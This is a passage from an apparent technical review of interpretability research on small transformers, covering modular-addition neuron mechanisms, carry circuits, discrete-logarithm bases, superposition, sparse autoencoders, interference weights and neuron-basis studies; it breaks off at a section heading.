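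It does contribute because the neurons are not perfectly single-frequency. A neuron's second-largest wave, its secondary frequency, almost always has twice the main frequency. For neurons at frequency 12 it is 24. For neurons at 22 it is 15, because frequencies 44 and 15 give the same cosine wave on whole numbers modulo 59. The phase of this wave is about 2φ + π. If its strength relative to the main wave is β, it adds the following to the pre-activation:

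−β cos ω(a − b) cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ)

Since the ½z half is linear, we can integrate this term separately. Multiplying by ½ and by the output weight cos(ωc + 2φ), and integrating over all phases, gives

−(π/2) β cos ω(a − b) cos ω(a + b − c)

This is again the wave that peaks at the right answer. When a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, cos ω(a − b) is −1, so the term is positive and largest where the pizza algorithm fails. When a and b are equal, the term is negative, which weakens the signal where it is already strong.

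The total strength of the answer wave is then roughly C |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| + D cos ω(a − b), with a negative D. The coefficients that Yip and colleagues list suggest that D is about −0.3 times C. With C = 1 and D = −0.3:

| Angle between a and b | Pizza factor | Secondary term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −0.30 | 0.70 |
| 60° | 0.87 | −0.15 | 0.72 |
| 90° | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 120° | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
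| 180° | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The clock formula assumes a constant strength, and the total is almost constant up to about 120°. For a single frequency with evenly spread angles, these values would give an R² of 0.97 for the clock formula and 0.91 for the pizza formula. Without the secondary term, the clock formula would have an R² of 0.81 and the pizza formula 1, so this fairly small correction is enough to change which formula fits better. For 27 and 0 at frequency 12, the secondary term raises the strength from 0.027 to about 0.33.

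This calculation leaves out the secondary wave's effect on the |z| half. Yip and colleagues show that with the full ReLU, each frequency still contributes cos ω(a + b − c) times a strength that depends only on a − b. They have no closed formula for this strength.

Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra waves earlier, as additional circles in the embedding, which they called accompanying pizzas. The formula they proposed for them equals −cos ω(a − b) cos ω(a + b − c), the same term as above. It can also be written as

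−½ [cos ω(2a − c) + cos ω(2b − c)]

so it lowers the scores of the answers 2a and 2b. He and colleagues proved that, with squaring and all frequencies equally represented, the logits have false peaks at exactly these two answers, half as high as the peak at the right one. For 27 + 0, they are at 54 and 0. The secondary frequencies therefore push down the wrong answers that this kind of algorithm tends to favour.

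The secondary frequencies have little effect on accuracy. Removing the accompanying circles lowered the accuracy of Zhong and colleagues' network only from 100% to 99.7%, because other frequencies usually make up for a weak pair. The secondary frequencies mainly make the right answer's lead more even across pairs, which reduces the loss.

The result is a network with a pizza mechanism and clock-like logits. Researchers dispute whether pizza and clock are distinct algorithms, partly because *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that neurons in both kinds of network have the same basic form. A later section covers the arguments.

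### How many networks fit

Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks with the same set-up but different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the choice of training pairs. They then repeated their checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| All neurons have the same main frequency in their input and output | 100 of 151 networks |
| Fewer than ten neurons are exceptions | a further 27 networks |
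| Output phases are twice the input phases, with R² above 0.9 at every key frequency | 78 of the first 100 |
| The gaps between phases have a standard deviation below their mean | 54 of the first 100 |
| The sums differ from the integrals by less than 10% | 295 of 358 frequency groups in the first 100 |

The first two checks leave out neurons whose largest component is a constant. About 84% of neurons had a secondary frequency twice the main one.

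Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most of the trained networks, but how well this holds up depends on how strict the standard is. Only 78 of the 151 networks, about half, fully pass both the frequency check and the phase check. But the check on gaps is too strict. Phases drawn at random from a uniform distribution have gaps with a standard deviation about equal to their mean, so they would fail it roughly half the time.

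In 27 of the networks that don't fit the description, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons read one frequency and write another, so the description probably still covers most of the computation. In the other 24, at least ten do. Yip and colleagues computed integration errors only for the 100 networks without exceptions, so it is unknown whether the 24 use a different method or a messier version of the same one. Of the 100, 22 have at least one frequency at which the phases don't double cleanly.

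*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that when a network with a single neuron is trained on this task, the neuron does not always settle on one frequency. This doesn't contradict the results for wide networks.

### When the two inputs have separate weights

A neuron's output phase is double its input phase because constant attention gives a and b the same weights. In a network with separate weights for the two inputs, each neuron has two input phases, φ_a and φ_b. The forum post *Interpreting Modular Addition in MLPs* examined such a network, with 100 neurons and modulus 113, and found that the output phase is close to φ_a + φ_b, which is double the input phase when φ_a and φ_b are equal.

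Separate phases also keep any pair from being weak in every neuron. The factor in front becomes |cos((ω(a − b) + φ_a − φ_b)/2)|, which vanishes for different pairs in different neurons. If the phases are independent, the factor's average across neurons is the same for every pair. This probably explains why Zhong and colleagues found that the logits hardly depended on a − b in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together.

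The phases don't have to be evenly spaced if there are enough neurons. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if φ_a and φ_b are random and the output phase is their sum, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. In the forum post's experiment, 256 random neurons gave over 95% accuracy, and 512 gave 100%.

The shape of the waves is less consistent across networks than the phase rule. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 ReLU neurons to add modulo 97, with 15 random seeds. The phase rule held almost perfectly for all neurons with clearly periodic weights, and removing the other neurons changed accuracy by only 0.0004 on average. But the input weights were close to square waves, which jump between two values, rather than cosines. Similar networks in He et al. and the forum post had cosine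 weights, so the shape seems to depend on the details of training.

Swaroop's results also show a weakness in a common test, which is to replace a network's weights with ideal waves and check whether it still adds. Swaroop trained some networks with 30% of the training answers deliberately wrong, and they got only 0.40% of unseen sums right. Replacing their weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and phases raised accuracy to 95.8%. The weights must therefore have contained nearly the right frequencies and phases, but the idealised formula was a bad description of what these networks computed.

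## Describing addition with carries

The networks that add modulo 113 or 59 read each number as a single token, so they never have to carry. Networks that do ordinary addition usually read and write numbers digit by digit, so a digit of the answer can depend on every input digit to its right. For example, 44444 + 55555 is 99999, while 44445 + 55555 is 100000.

People handle carries by starting at the units. A transformer that writes from left to right has to produce the leading digit right after it reads "=". If the answer is 100000, it must resolve the whole chain of carries before it writes the first 1. A description has to explain how the network does this as well as how it adds two digits.

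Column 0 is the rightmost column, sₙ is the sum of the two digits in column n, and Aₙ is the answer digit there. A column with sₙ ≥ 10 sends a carry to its left, and a column with sₙ ≤ 8 never does. A column with sₙ = 9 passes on a carry if it receives one. A long chain of carries therefore requires a run of columns that sum to 9, like the four in 44445 + 55555.

### A one-layer network with a reach of two columns

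Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and three attention heads to add 5-digit numbers. They first listed the subtasks that any correct method has to cover:

| Subtask | Definition |
|---|---|
| Base add | sₙ mod 10 |
| Make carry 1 | Is sₙ ≥ 10? |
| Make sum 9 | Is sₙ = 9? |
| Use carry 1 | Add the carry that the next column to the right makes |
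| Use sum 9 | Pass a carry on through a column that sums to 9 |

They then assigned subtasks to heads. From "=" onwards, each head attends to the digit pairs from left to right. The three heads are one token apart, so together they cover three neighbouring columns at each step. For A₃, one head does base add on column 3, another computes whether column 2 makes a carry, sums to 9 or does neither, and the third computes whether column 1 makes a carry. The MLP maps each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 combinations to an answer digit.

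The evidence for the base-add head is good. Replacing the head's output with its average raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez conjecture that the MLP stores the right digit for each of the 60 combinations. They note that it is large enough to do so, but they did not test this.

As a formula, the description is

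Aₙ = (sₙ + c) mod 10

where c = 1 if sₙ₋₁ ≥ 10, or if sₙ₋₁ = 9 and sₙ₋₂ ≥ 10, and c = 0 otherwise. For 44445 + 55555 it gives:

| Answer digit | sₙ | sₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₂ | Formula | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₅ | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| A₄ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A₃ | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| A₂ | 9 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A₁ | 9 | 10 | – | 0 | 0 |
| A₀ | 10 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

The predicted answer is 099000. The prediction is most certain for A₃, because the network does some extra computation for A₄ and A₅ that Quirke and Barez have not worked out.

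The formula fails whenever a carry has to pass through two or more columns that sum to 9. The trained network did have a low loss on sums like 45 + 55 and a high loss on sums like 445 + 555. This failure was predicted in a limited sense, since long chains were already listed as the hardest subtask, which the network would need to resolve from right to left. But the failure is not an independent test of the account of the heads, because that account comes after the loss curves in the paper.

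The failure rate is a further check on the formula. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 10 sum to 9 and 45 sum to at least 10. A chain that breaks the formula can start in column 0, 1 or 2, so the formula should get 3 × 0.45 × 0.1² = 1.35% of random 5-digit sums wrong. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that a retrained one-layer network of this kind got 12,621 of a million questions wrong, or 1.26%. The two rates are close, but comparing them assumes that the test questions were uniformly random, which the paper doesn't specify.

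The same paper describes the one-layer network as handling only carries from the adjacent column, and reports that it answers 555 + 446 with 0901. A network with that limit would fail on about 17% of random sums, but this one is right about 99% of the time, so the description must be incomplete.

### A third state for columns that sum to 9

More attention heads did not fix the problem, nor did more training examples with long chains. A second layer did. From the resulting two-layer networks, Quirke and colleagues derived an exact algorithm that works from left to right. It sorts columns into three states instead of two:

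STₙ = 0 if sₙ ≤ 8, 1 if sₙ ≥ 10, and U (uncertain) if sₙ = 9

In column 0, a sum of 9 counts as 0, because no carry can arrive there. (The printed definition gives column 0 the value 0 for every sum, but the rest of the algorithm needs a 1 when the sum is 10 or more.) The states combine as follows:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise

SV₀ = ST₀ and SVₙ = TriAdd(STₙ, SVₙ₋₁)

Aₙ = (SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁) mod 10, with SAₙ = sₙ mod 10

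SVₙ is the final carry out of column n. In effect, TriAdd finds the first column from the left that doesn't sum to 9. The grouping of the columns doesn't affect the result, so a network can combine the leading columns before it reads the units column.

For one 5-digit network, Quirke and colleagues list the heads and MLPs that carry out each step. Applied to 44445 + 55555, their list gives:

| Last token read | Step | Parts | Result |
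|---|---|---|---|
| third digit of 55555 | ST₂ | layer 0: head 1, MLP | U |
| fourth digit | ST₁ | layer 0: head 1, MLP | U |
| fifth digit | SV₁ = TriAdd(ST₁, ST₀) | layer 0: head 1, MLP | 1 |
| = | SV₃ = TriAdd(ST₃, TriAdd(ST₂, SV₁)) | layer 0: head 1 | 1 |
| = | ST₄ | layer 0: head 2 | U |
| = | SV₄ = TriAdd(ST₄, SV₃) | layer 0: MLP | 1 |
| = | A₅ = SV₄ | layer 1: MLP | **1** |
| A₅ | A₄ from SA₄ = 9 and SV₃ = 1 | heads 0 and 2 for SA, head 1 for the carry, both MLPs | **0** |
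| A₄ | A₃ from SA₃ = 9 and SV₂ = 1 | same | **0** |
| A₃ | A₂ from SA₂ = 9 and SV₁ = 1 | same | **0** |
| A₂ | A₁ from SA₁ = 9 and the units' carry, 1 | same | **0** |
| A₁ | A₀ = 10 mod 10 | heads 0 and 2, MLPs | **0** |

The units column determines every carry here. If the last digit of 44445 were 4 instead of 5, ST₀ and every SV would be 0, and the answer would be 099999.

The step for A₂ shows that a trained network can do redundant work. The network works out the state of column 1 again, although it could reuse the SV₁ from the fifth digit. It uses the earlier value only if the two disagree, as they do in this sum, where the new value is U and the earlier one is 1.

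Two-layer addition networks are much more accurate than one-layer ones. Of 15 two-layer networks, the 13 that add numbers of 5 to 13 digits each got at most three of a million questions wrong. The 14-digit network got 199 wrong, and the 15-digit network got 10 wrong. These results give little evidence about the longest carry chains, because a million uniformly random 10-digit sums are unlikely to include even one chain that runs the whole length. However, Quirke and colleagues report that their networks solve sums such as 5555555555 + 4444444448.

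Running the algorithm as a Python program gave no errors on a million sums, which shows that the algorithm is correct but not that the networks use it. Interventions provide evidence that they do. In a 5-digit network, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of the 152 combinations of network part and token position and replaced the activations at the rest with averages. The network retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with 0% for a random set of 48. When they used activations from other questions instead of averages, the network retained 62%.

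Quirke and colleagues also traced the carry in networks for 6-digit and 8-digit addition. When they swapped in activations that changed only the deciding carry, the expected answer digit changed and no others did. But the timing in these networks differs from the table. The combined carry became readable only at the position where the network uses it, two or three tokens later than the algorithm needs it. The researchers also did not establish that any single head picks out the deciding column.

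### Where other networks hold the carry

The left-to-right problem disappears if a network produces all its answer digits at once. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, studied two-layer networks that add 3-digit numbers this way, with attention in both directions. The first layer adds the digits in each column and separates sums below 10 from sums of 10 or more. In the second layer, one head does the most to determine which columns receive a carry, and the final MLP adds the 1.

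Removing this MLP barely affected sums without carries. Where the hundreds digit needed a carry from the tens, accuracy on that digit fell to 14%, and in the other 86% of cases the digit was exactly one too low. Kruthoff then removed only the neurons that were more active on sums with carries. This stopped the network from carrying at all but had little effect on other sums. These were about 86 of the layer's 128 neurons, so the result narrows down the location only slightly and doesn't explain how the neurons add 1.

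*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found a similar division of labour by a different method, training a four-layer network on two-digit sums with a penalty on attention connections. The network's first layer links each answer digit to the matching input digits, and its second computes the carry.

Carries in multiplication can be much larger than 1. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer networks to multiply 4-digit numbers, where carries reached 30 in their data. With a space between digits, the best network got 89% of products right, versus 1% without spaces. At the space before each answer digit, the residual stream encodes the incoming carry as an angle on a ring.

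To test this for one of the middle digits, Satariyan and colleagues replaced the activation at that space with the one from another product that had a different carry but, in most cases, the same column sum. When they did this after the fifth of the six layers, the digit changed to match the new carry in 84% of cases. Because the column sums usually matched, the position might hold either the carry itself or the column's total including the carry. The test locates the carry but doesn't show how the network computes it.

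### Reusing an adder for subtraction

Subtraction has the same structure, with borrows in place of carries. A column borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, doesn't borrow if it is larger, and is uncertain if the two are equal. When the answer is negative, as in 325 − 329 = −4, the upper digits are subtracted from the lower ones instead. A network that adds and subtracts therefore needs three possible results for each column. For the digits 7 and 9, these are 6 for addition, 8 for subtraction with a positive answer, and 2 for subtraction with a negative answer.

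Quirke and colleagues copied the weights of a trained addition network into a larger one and trained it on 80% subtraction and 20% addition. In one such network, training left most of the copied parts in use:

| Question type | Share of the 48 copied parts in use |
|---|---|
| Addition | 88% |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 83% |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 60% |

Heads that had done base add typically came to compute all three results at once, and parts that had handled carries came to handle borrows as well. Networks trained on addition and subtraction from scratch showed the same sharing, so it doesn't depend on copying weights from the adder. Resetting the copied weights to their old values every 100 steps made the networks less accurate, which suggests that the adder had to change to become useful for subtraction.

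A network can use the same parts for addition and subtraction but represent carries and borrows differently. In a 6-digit network, the two kinds of subtraction encode the borrow along nearly the same direction (the cosine between them is about 0.9), while addition encodes the carry along a very different one (about 0.21). The last layer selects the right result, but no single direction in the activations switches the network from subtraction to addition.

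The subtraction results also showed that the map of parts was incomplete. Keeping only the mapped parts of this network preserved 89% of its accuracy on addition, but only about half on positive-answer subtraction and 37% on negative-answer subtraction. The map left out several heads that deliver the borrow, because removing any one of them had almost no effect while the others remained. Restoring about ten heads raised accuracy on subtraction to at least 94% of the original.

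### Looking up the numbers first

An adder can also be one part of a larger circuit. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on questions such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?", with addition modulo 59. The network has one head per layer and an MLP only in the second layer. It works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number attends to the variable before it, so the position of 17 now also carries the label b. The final "=" attends to the two terms of the sum, b and 19.
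2. In the second layer, "=" attends to the numbers it needs. The QK circuit gives the highest score where the two variable labels match, as in an induction head.
3. The OV circuit passes on 17 and 19, and the MLP adds them to get 36.

The third step is the same when the question contains only numbers. Exoo and colleagues checked this by computing W_U MLP(OV(n) + OV(m)) for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, without running the rest of the network. The result was right for all but two pairs (99.94%). The separation also explains how the network generalises to questions with a variable on a side of the plus sign where it never appeared in training. The network got 99.6% of these questions right.

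They describe each neuron's pre-activation as a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one for each number. This is the same kind of formula as the one for the constant-attention networks that add modulo 59.

*Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (Mahajne and Moldwin, 2026) describes a lookup circuit small enough to draw completely. Its input contains digits and plus signs, but after a "+" the network must output the most recent even number, not a sum. For example, the correct output after 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 + is 6. The network has one layer, one head and a two-dimensional residual stream, so every token, query, key and value is a point in the plane.

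The drawings show each step. The dot product between the query for "+" and a key is largest for even numbers, and larger for recent ones than for older ones. The value vector of the 6 then moves the "+" into the region of the plane where the output layers predict 6. The feed-forward layer is the least explained part, even here. Mahajne and Moldwin draw which token the model predicts after this layer for each point in the plane, but don't derive those regions from the layer's 32 neurons.

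### From subtasks to weights

*Assign and Add* gives a formula for its neurons, whereas the table for 44445 + 55555 lists only the function each part computes. One row of the table assigns SV₃, a nested function of four columns, to a single attention head. At least two different sets of weights could make the head compute SV₃.

One way for the head to find the carry is to attend only to the leftmost column that doesn't sum to 9 and copy its state. Another is to attend to all the columns with fixed weights. Suppose a column contributes 1 if it makes a carry, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 if it is uncertain because it sums to 9. If the attention weights are in the ratio 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 from left to right, the sign of the total gives the carry, because each weight is larger than the sum of the weights to its right. For 44445 + 55555, columns 3 to 0 give 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, which is positive, so there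 is a carry.

Both versions give the same row in the table and the same answers, but they should fail differently. With fixed weights, the units column contributes less as numbers get longer, so its effect should eventually become too small to detect. Quirke and colleagues found that the carry was harder to separate in the activations of networks that add 10- to 13-digit numbers, and they consider this consistent with such a place-value code. This finding isn't proof, and only an analysis of the head's QK and OV circuits could show which version the network uses.

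Fixed weights can make the three states unnecessary. Liu (2026), in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, trained a network whose first block weights neighbouring columns roughly in the ratio 1:10:100, with similar weights for both numbers. If the ratios were exact, the last three columns of 44445 + 55555 would give 100 × 9 + 10 × 9 + 10 = 1,000. A carry leaves these columns whenever the total is at least 1,000. A network that worked this way would match the table of subtasks without any part that marks a column as uncertain.

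Researchers who set the weights by hand have to specify such choices. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) specifies the query and key matrices of a head that adds digits without carries, and reserves separate entries of the residual stream for digit sums and carries. *TinyAdder* is a two-layer transformer that adds 10-digit numbers without errors using 36 hand-set parameters, not counting direct copies.

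Trained adders can also be small. For a public contest that Papailiopoulos maintains, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex initially produced trained networks with 6,080 and 1,644 parameters, respectively, and other entrants have since used far fewer. The network with hand-set weights proves that a transformer of its size can add, but training may find a different solution.

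## Choosing the units and the basis of a description

The addition networks looked orderly because researchers wrote the networks' weights as waves in the numbers being added. An equally orderly network can look random in the wrong basis. For example, Furuta and colleagues reported in 2024 that networks that multiply modulo 113 use waves of all frequencies, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that this apparent mess comes from the choice of waves.

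### Multiplication as addition of logarithms

For any prime p, there is a number g whose powers modulo p give every number from 1 to p − 1. Such a g is called a primitive root, and the exponent that produces a number is that number's discrete logarithm. For example, 3 is a primitive root modulo 7. Its powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and 3⁶ is 1 again.

Multiplying powers of 3 adds their exponents, so multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 7 is addition modulo 6 with each number renamed as its exponent. For 4 × 5, the exponents are also 4 and 5, because 3⁴ is 4 and 3⁵ is 5 modulo 7. Their sum is 9, which is 3 modulo 6, and 3³ is 6 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives 20, which is also 6 modulo 7.

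A network can therefore multiply with the clock algorithm if its embedding contains waves in the logarithm:

| a | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log a | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| cos(2π log a/6) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| sin(2π log a/6) | 0 | 0.866 | 0.866 | −0.866 | −0.866 | 0 |

Sorted by logarithm, the cosine row reads 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, which is one smooth cycle. Sorted by a, it zigzags, and writing the two rows as ordinary waves takes all three available frequencies:

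cos(2π log a/6) = 0.292 sin(2πa/7) + 0.458 sin(4πa/7) + 0.750 sin(6πa/7)

sin(2π log a/6) = 0.697 sin(2πa/7) − 0.602 sin(4πa/7) + 0.096 sin(6πa/7)

The combined strength of the first ordinary frequency is √(0.292² + 0.697²) = 0.756. The other two frequencies have the same strength, so a perfect circle in the logarithm has an exactly flat ordinary spectrum. A classical result about Gauss sums shows that this is true for every prime.

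Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer with the same architecture and training settings as the modulo-113 addition network, leaving out the number 0, which has no logarithm. The two bases gave very different pictures of the same weights:

| Measure | Ordinary waves | Waves in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of the embedding's frequencies | 0.071 | 0.579 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
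| Neurons with over 85% of their variation at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The Gini coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 when a single one dominates.

The task determines the basis before anyone looks at the weights. The only free choice is the primitive root, and a different root only renames the frequencies. Fixing the basis in advance answers the objection that any weights will look simple in some basis if one searches long enough.

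The new basis also shows a difference from addition. The key frequencies are 2, 8, 47 and 56, and the logarithms repeat after 112 steps, and 112 is not prime. The wrong answer 113 − ab is 56 steps away from the right one. At frequencies 2, 8 and 56, those steps make a whole number of turns, so the two answers score the same. Only frequency 47 separates them. In the addition network, every key frequency distinguishes all 113 answers.

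Nguyen found the same kind of spectrum for ten primes and in about 80% of training runs with different random seeds. But Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence is weaker than for addition, where one frequency in the embedding was barely used.

### Superposition and the move away from neurons

For most of what a language model does, algebra does not determine the right basis. Neurons are the obvious candidates because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

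The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different direction for each feature, with slight overlap between the directions. *Zoom In* introduced this idea with a circuit from InceptionV1.

Two neurons can hold three features this way, with directions 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative values into 0 and recovers the right answer. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both can still be detected, but at half strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once.

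A network can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, two features can lie at right angles to each other but at 45° to the axes of two neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons, and rotating the basis separates the features.

Early measurements suggested that neurons were poor units of description. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the one-layer language model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. That same year, OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

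### Features learned by a second network

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes a vector of activations x, converts it into a much longer list f in which most entries are zero, and rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Training minimises the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries of f. Each entry of f is a learned feature, and its column of W_dec is the feature's direction. A transcoder is similar, but it takes the input of a feed-forward layer and predicts the layer's output, so its features replace the neurons in a circuit.

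The main argument for learned features is that people can often name what each feature responds to and that the method scales. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model.

The arguments against them concern accuracy. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list several problems:

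- The reconstruction is imperfect, so a circuit made of features also needs error terms that nobody can interpret.
- One concept can split into several features, or a general feature can stay silent where a more specific one takes over.
- Following a model through training takes extra computation, because the features must keep up with the changing model.

Using learned features as units also assumes that a direction has one meaning and that its length expresses how strongly that meaning is present. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length. This shows that a feature's label may hold only for a certain range of strengths. Because Hewitt trained the vector to do this, the result doesn't show how common such directions are in normal operation.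 The same caution applies to neurons, since each neuron also writes along one fixed direction.

### Large weights that do not help

Even with well-chosen units, the connections between them can mislead. In a small transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a 256-dimensional residual stream, the direct path from tokens to logits is a table of 16.8 million entries. Training can't set these entries independently because they all pass through the same 256 dimensions, so strengthening one connection also changes others. An interference weight is a connection that arises this way and either has no use or makes the predictions worse.

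In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider this a central obstacle to describing a whole model. They say they studied attribution graphs, which trace a model's computation on one prompt at a time, mainly to avoid it.

In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson identified interference weights in a trained transformer with one layer, four heads, 1,024 neurons and 2.9 million parameters (*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). They replaced the model's neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, which gave 331 million weights.

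They measured two things for each weight. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove it. Its effectiveness is how much it changes the output probabilities, in either direction. For a weight w that leads directly to a logit, the estimate is

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source and p the probability of the target token. The formula explains how a large weight can be unimportant. Suppose s = 1. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, about 18,000 times as much.

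After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model has to predict the final "E". The largest direct weight from the last token, "IN", is unimportant because it leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Sorting the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves this one far down the list and puts the weight to "E" second.

A single weight can also be misleading because other weights can cancel its effect. For example, one feature responds to line breaks, but its largest positive weights come from position vectors. The same position information reaches the feature through attention with the opposite sign, so the two contributions add up to a nearly constant offset.

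Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.4. But the remaining 30% are about 99 million weights, 34 times the original model's parameter count. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues therefore doubt that a better filter would be enough, and suspect that a simple description needs a different basis. Their transcoder also had some polysemantic features, which may account for part of the remaining complexity.

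### Changing the weights instead of the activations

Some researchers split up a network's weights. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, for example, writes them as a sum of components. It favours simple components, only a few of which matter on any one input. A component can cover part of a matrix or several matrices, so it need not follow the boundaries between heads and neurons. Because the components are meant to add up to the original weights, the description stays close to the network itself. Turner and colleagues expect these components to interfere with each other too, since they also communicate through the residual stream.

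Another approach is to train networks that are easier to describe. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero, then pruning the network further to isolate a circuit for each task. According to Turner and colleagues' summary, having fewer nonzero weights made the networks easier to interpret but less capable, and larger networks offered a better trade-off.

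When Drori repeated the experiment, however, some circuits were small and readable but unfaithful to what the network computed. The method also produces a new network, so its circuits don't directly explain a model already trained the usual way.

### The case for returning to neurons

Arora and colleagues found that earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage. Those comparisons used the entries of the feed-forward layer's output, W_out m, which has no special basis, instead of the neuron activations m.

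Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". They ranked units by their estimated effect on this difference, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the rest with their average values. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of layer outputs. With a better way of estimating effects, about 200 neurons preserved nearly the whole logit difference, and removing them eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. The sentences followed four simple templates, so we can't conclude from this result that less regular behaviour also has small circuits.

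*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) goes further and disputes the original evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped discover the InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. According to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination, so the network wasn't storing the car there. Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's messy late layers to its architecture. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with later architectural improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

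Cammarata proposes that a neuron in a language model often starts with one function and later adds related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic.

Neurons in many current models multiply two weighted sums, so unlike ReLU neurons they can be strongly negative as well as positive. Each sign of a neuron's activation is called a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay reporting these audits as a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job.

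The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested more specific claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts raised the loss by 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role in the circuits they took part in or one role that mattered far more than the others.

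Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then gave the descriptions to another model, which predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. This test was easy because the comparison was with random text, so a vague description such as "about geography" could pass. A harder test was to simulate strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the original model repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

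*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looks at what neurons write instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

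Whether the "John" neuron is polysemantic thus depends on what is being described. "Adds John" is enough to describe its output, but a description of the whole circuit must also explain why two unrelated inputs activate the neuron, and each input needs its own explanation.

Neurons were also useful in practice, without extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

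### Objections to the neuron results

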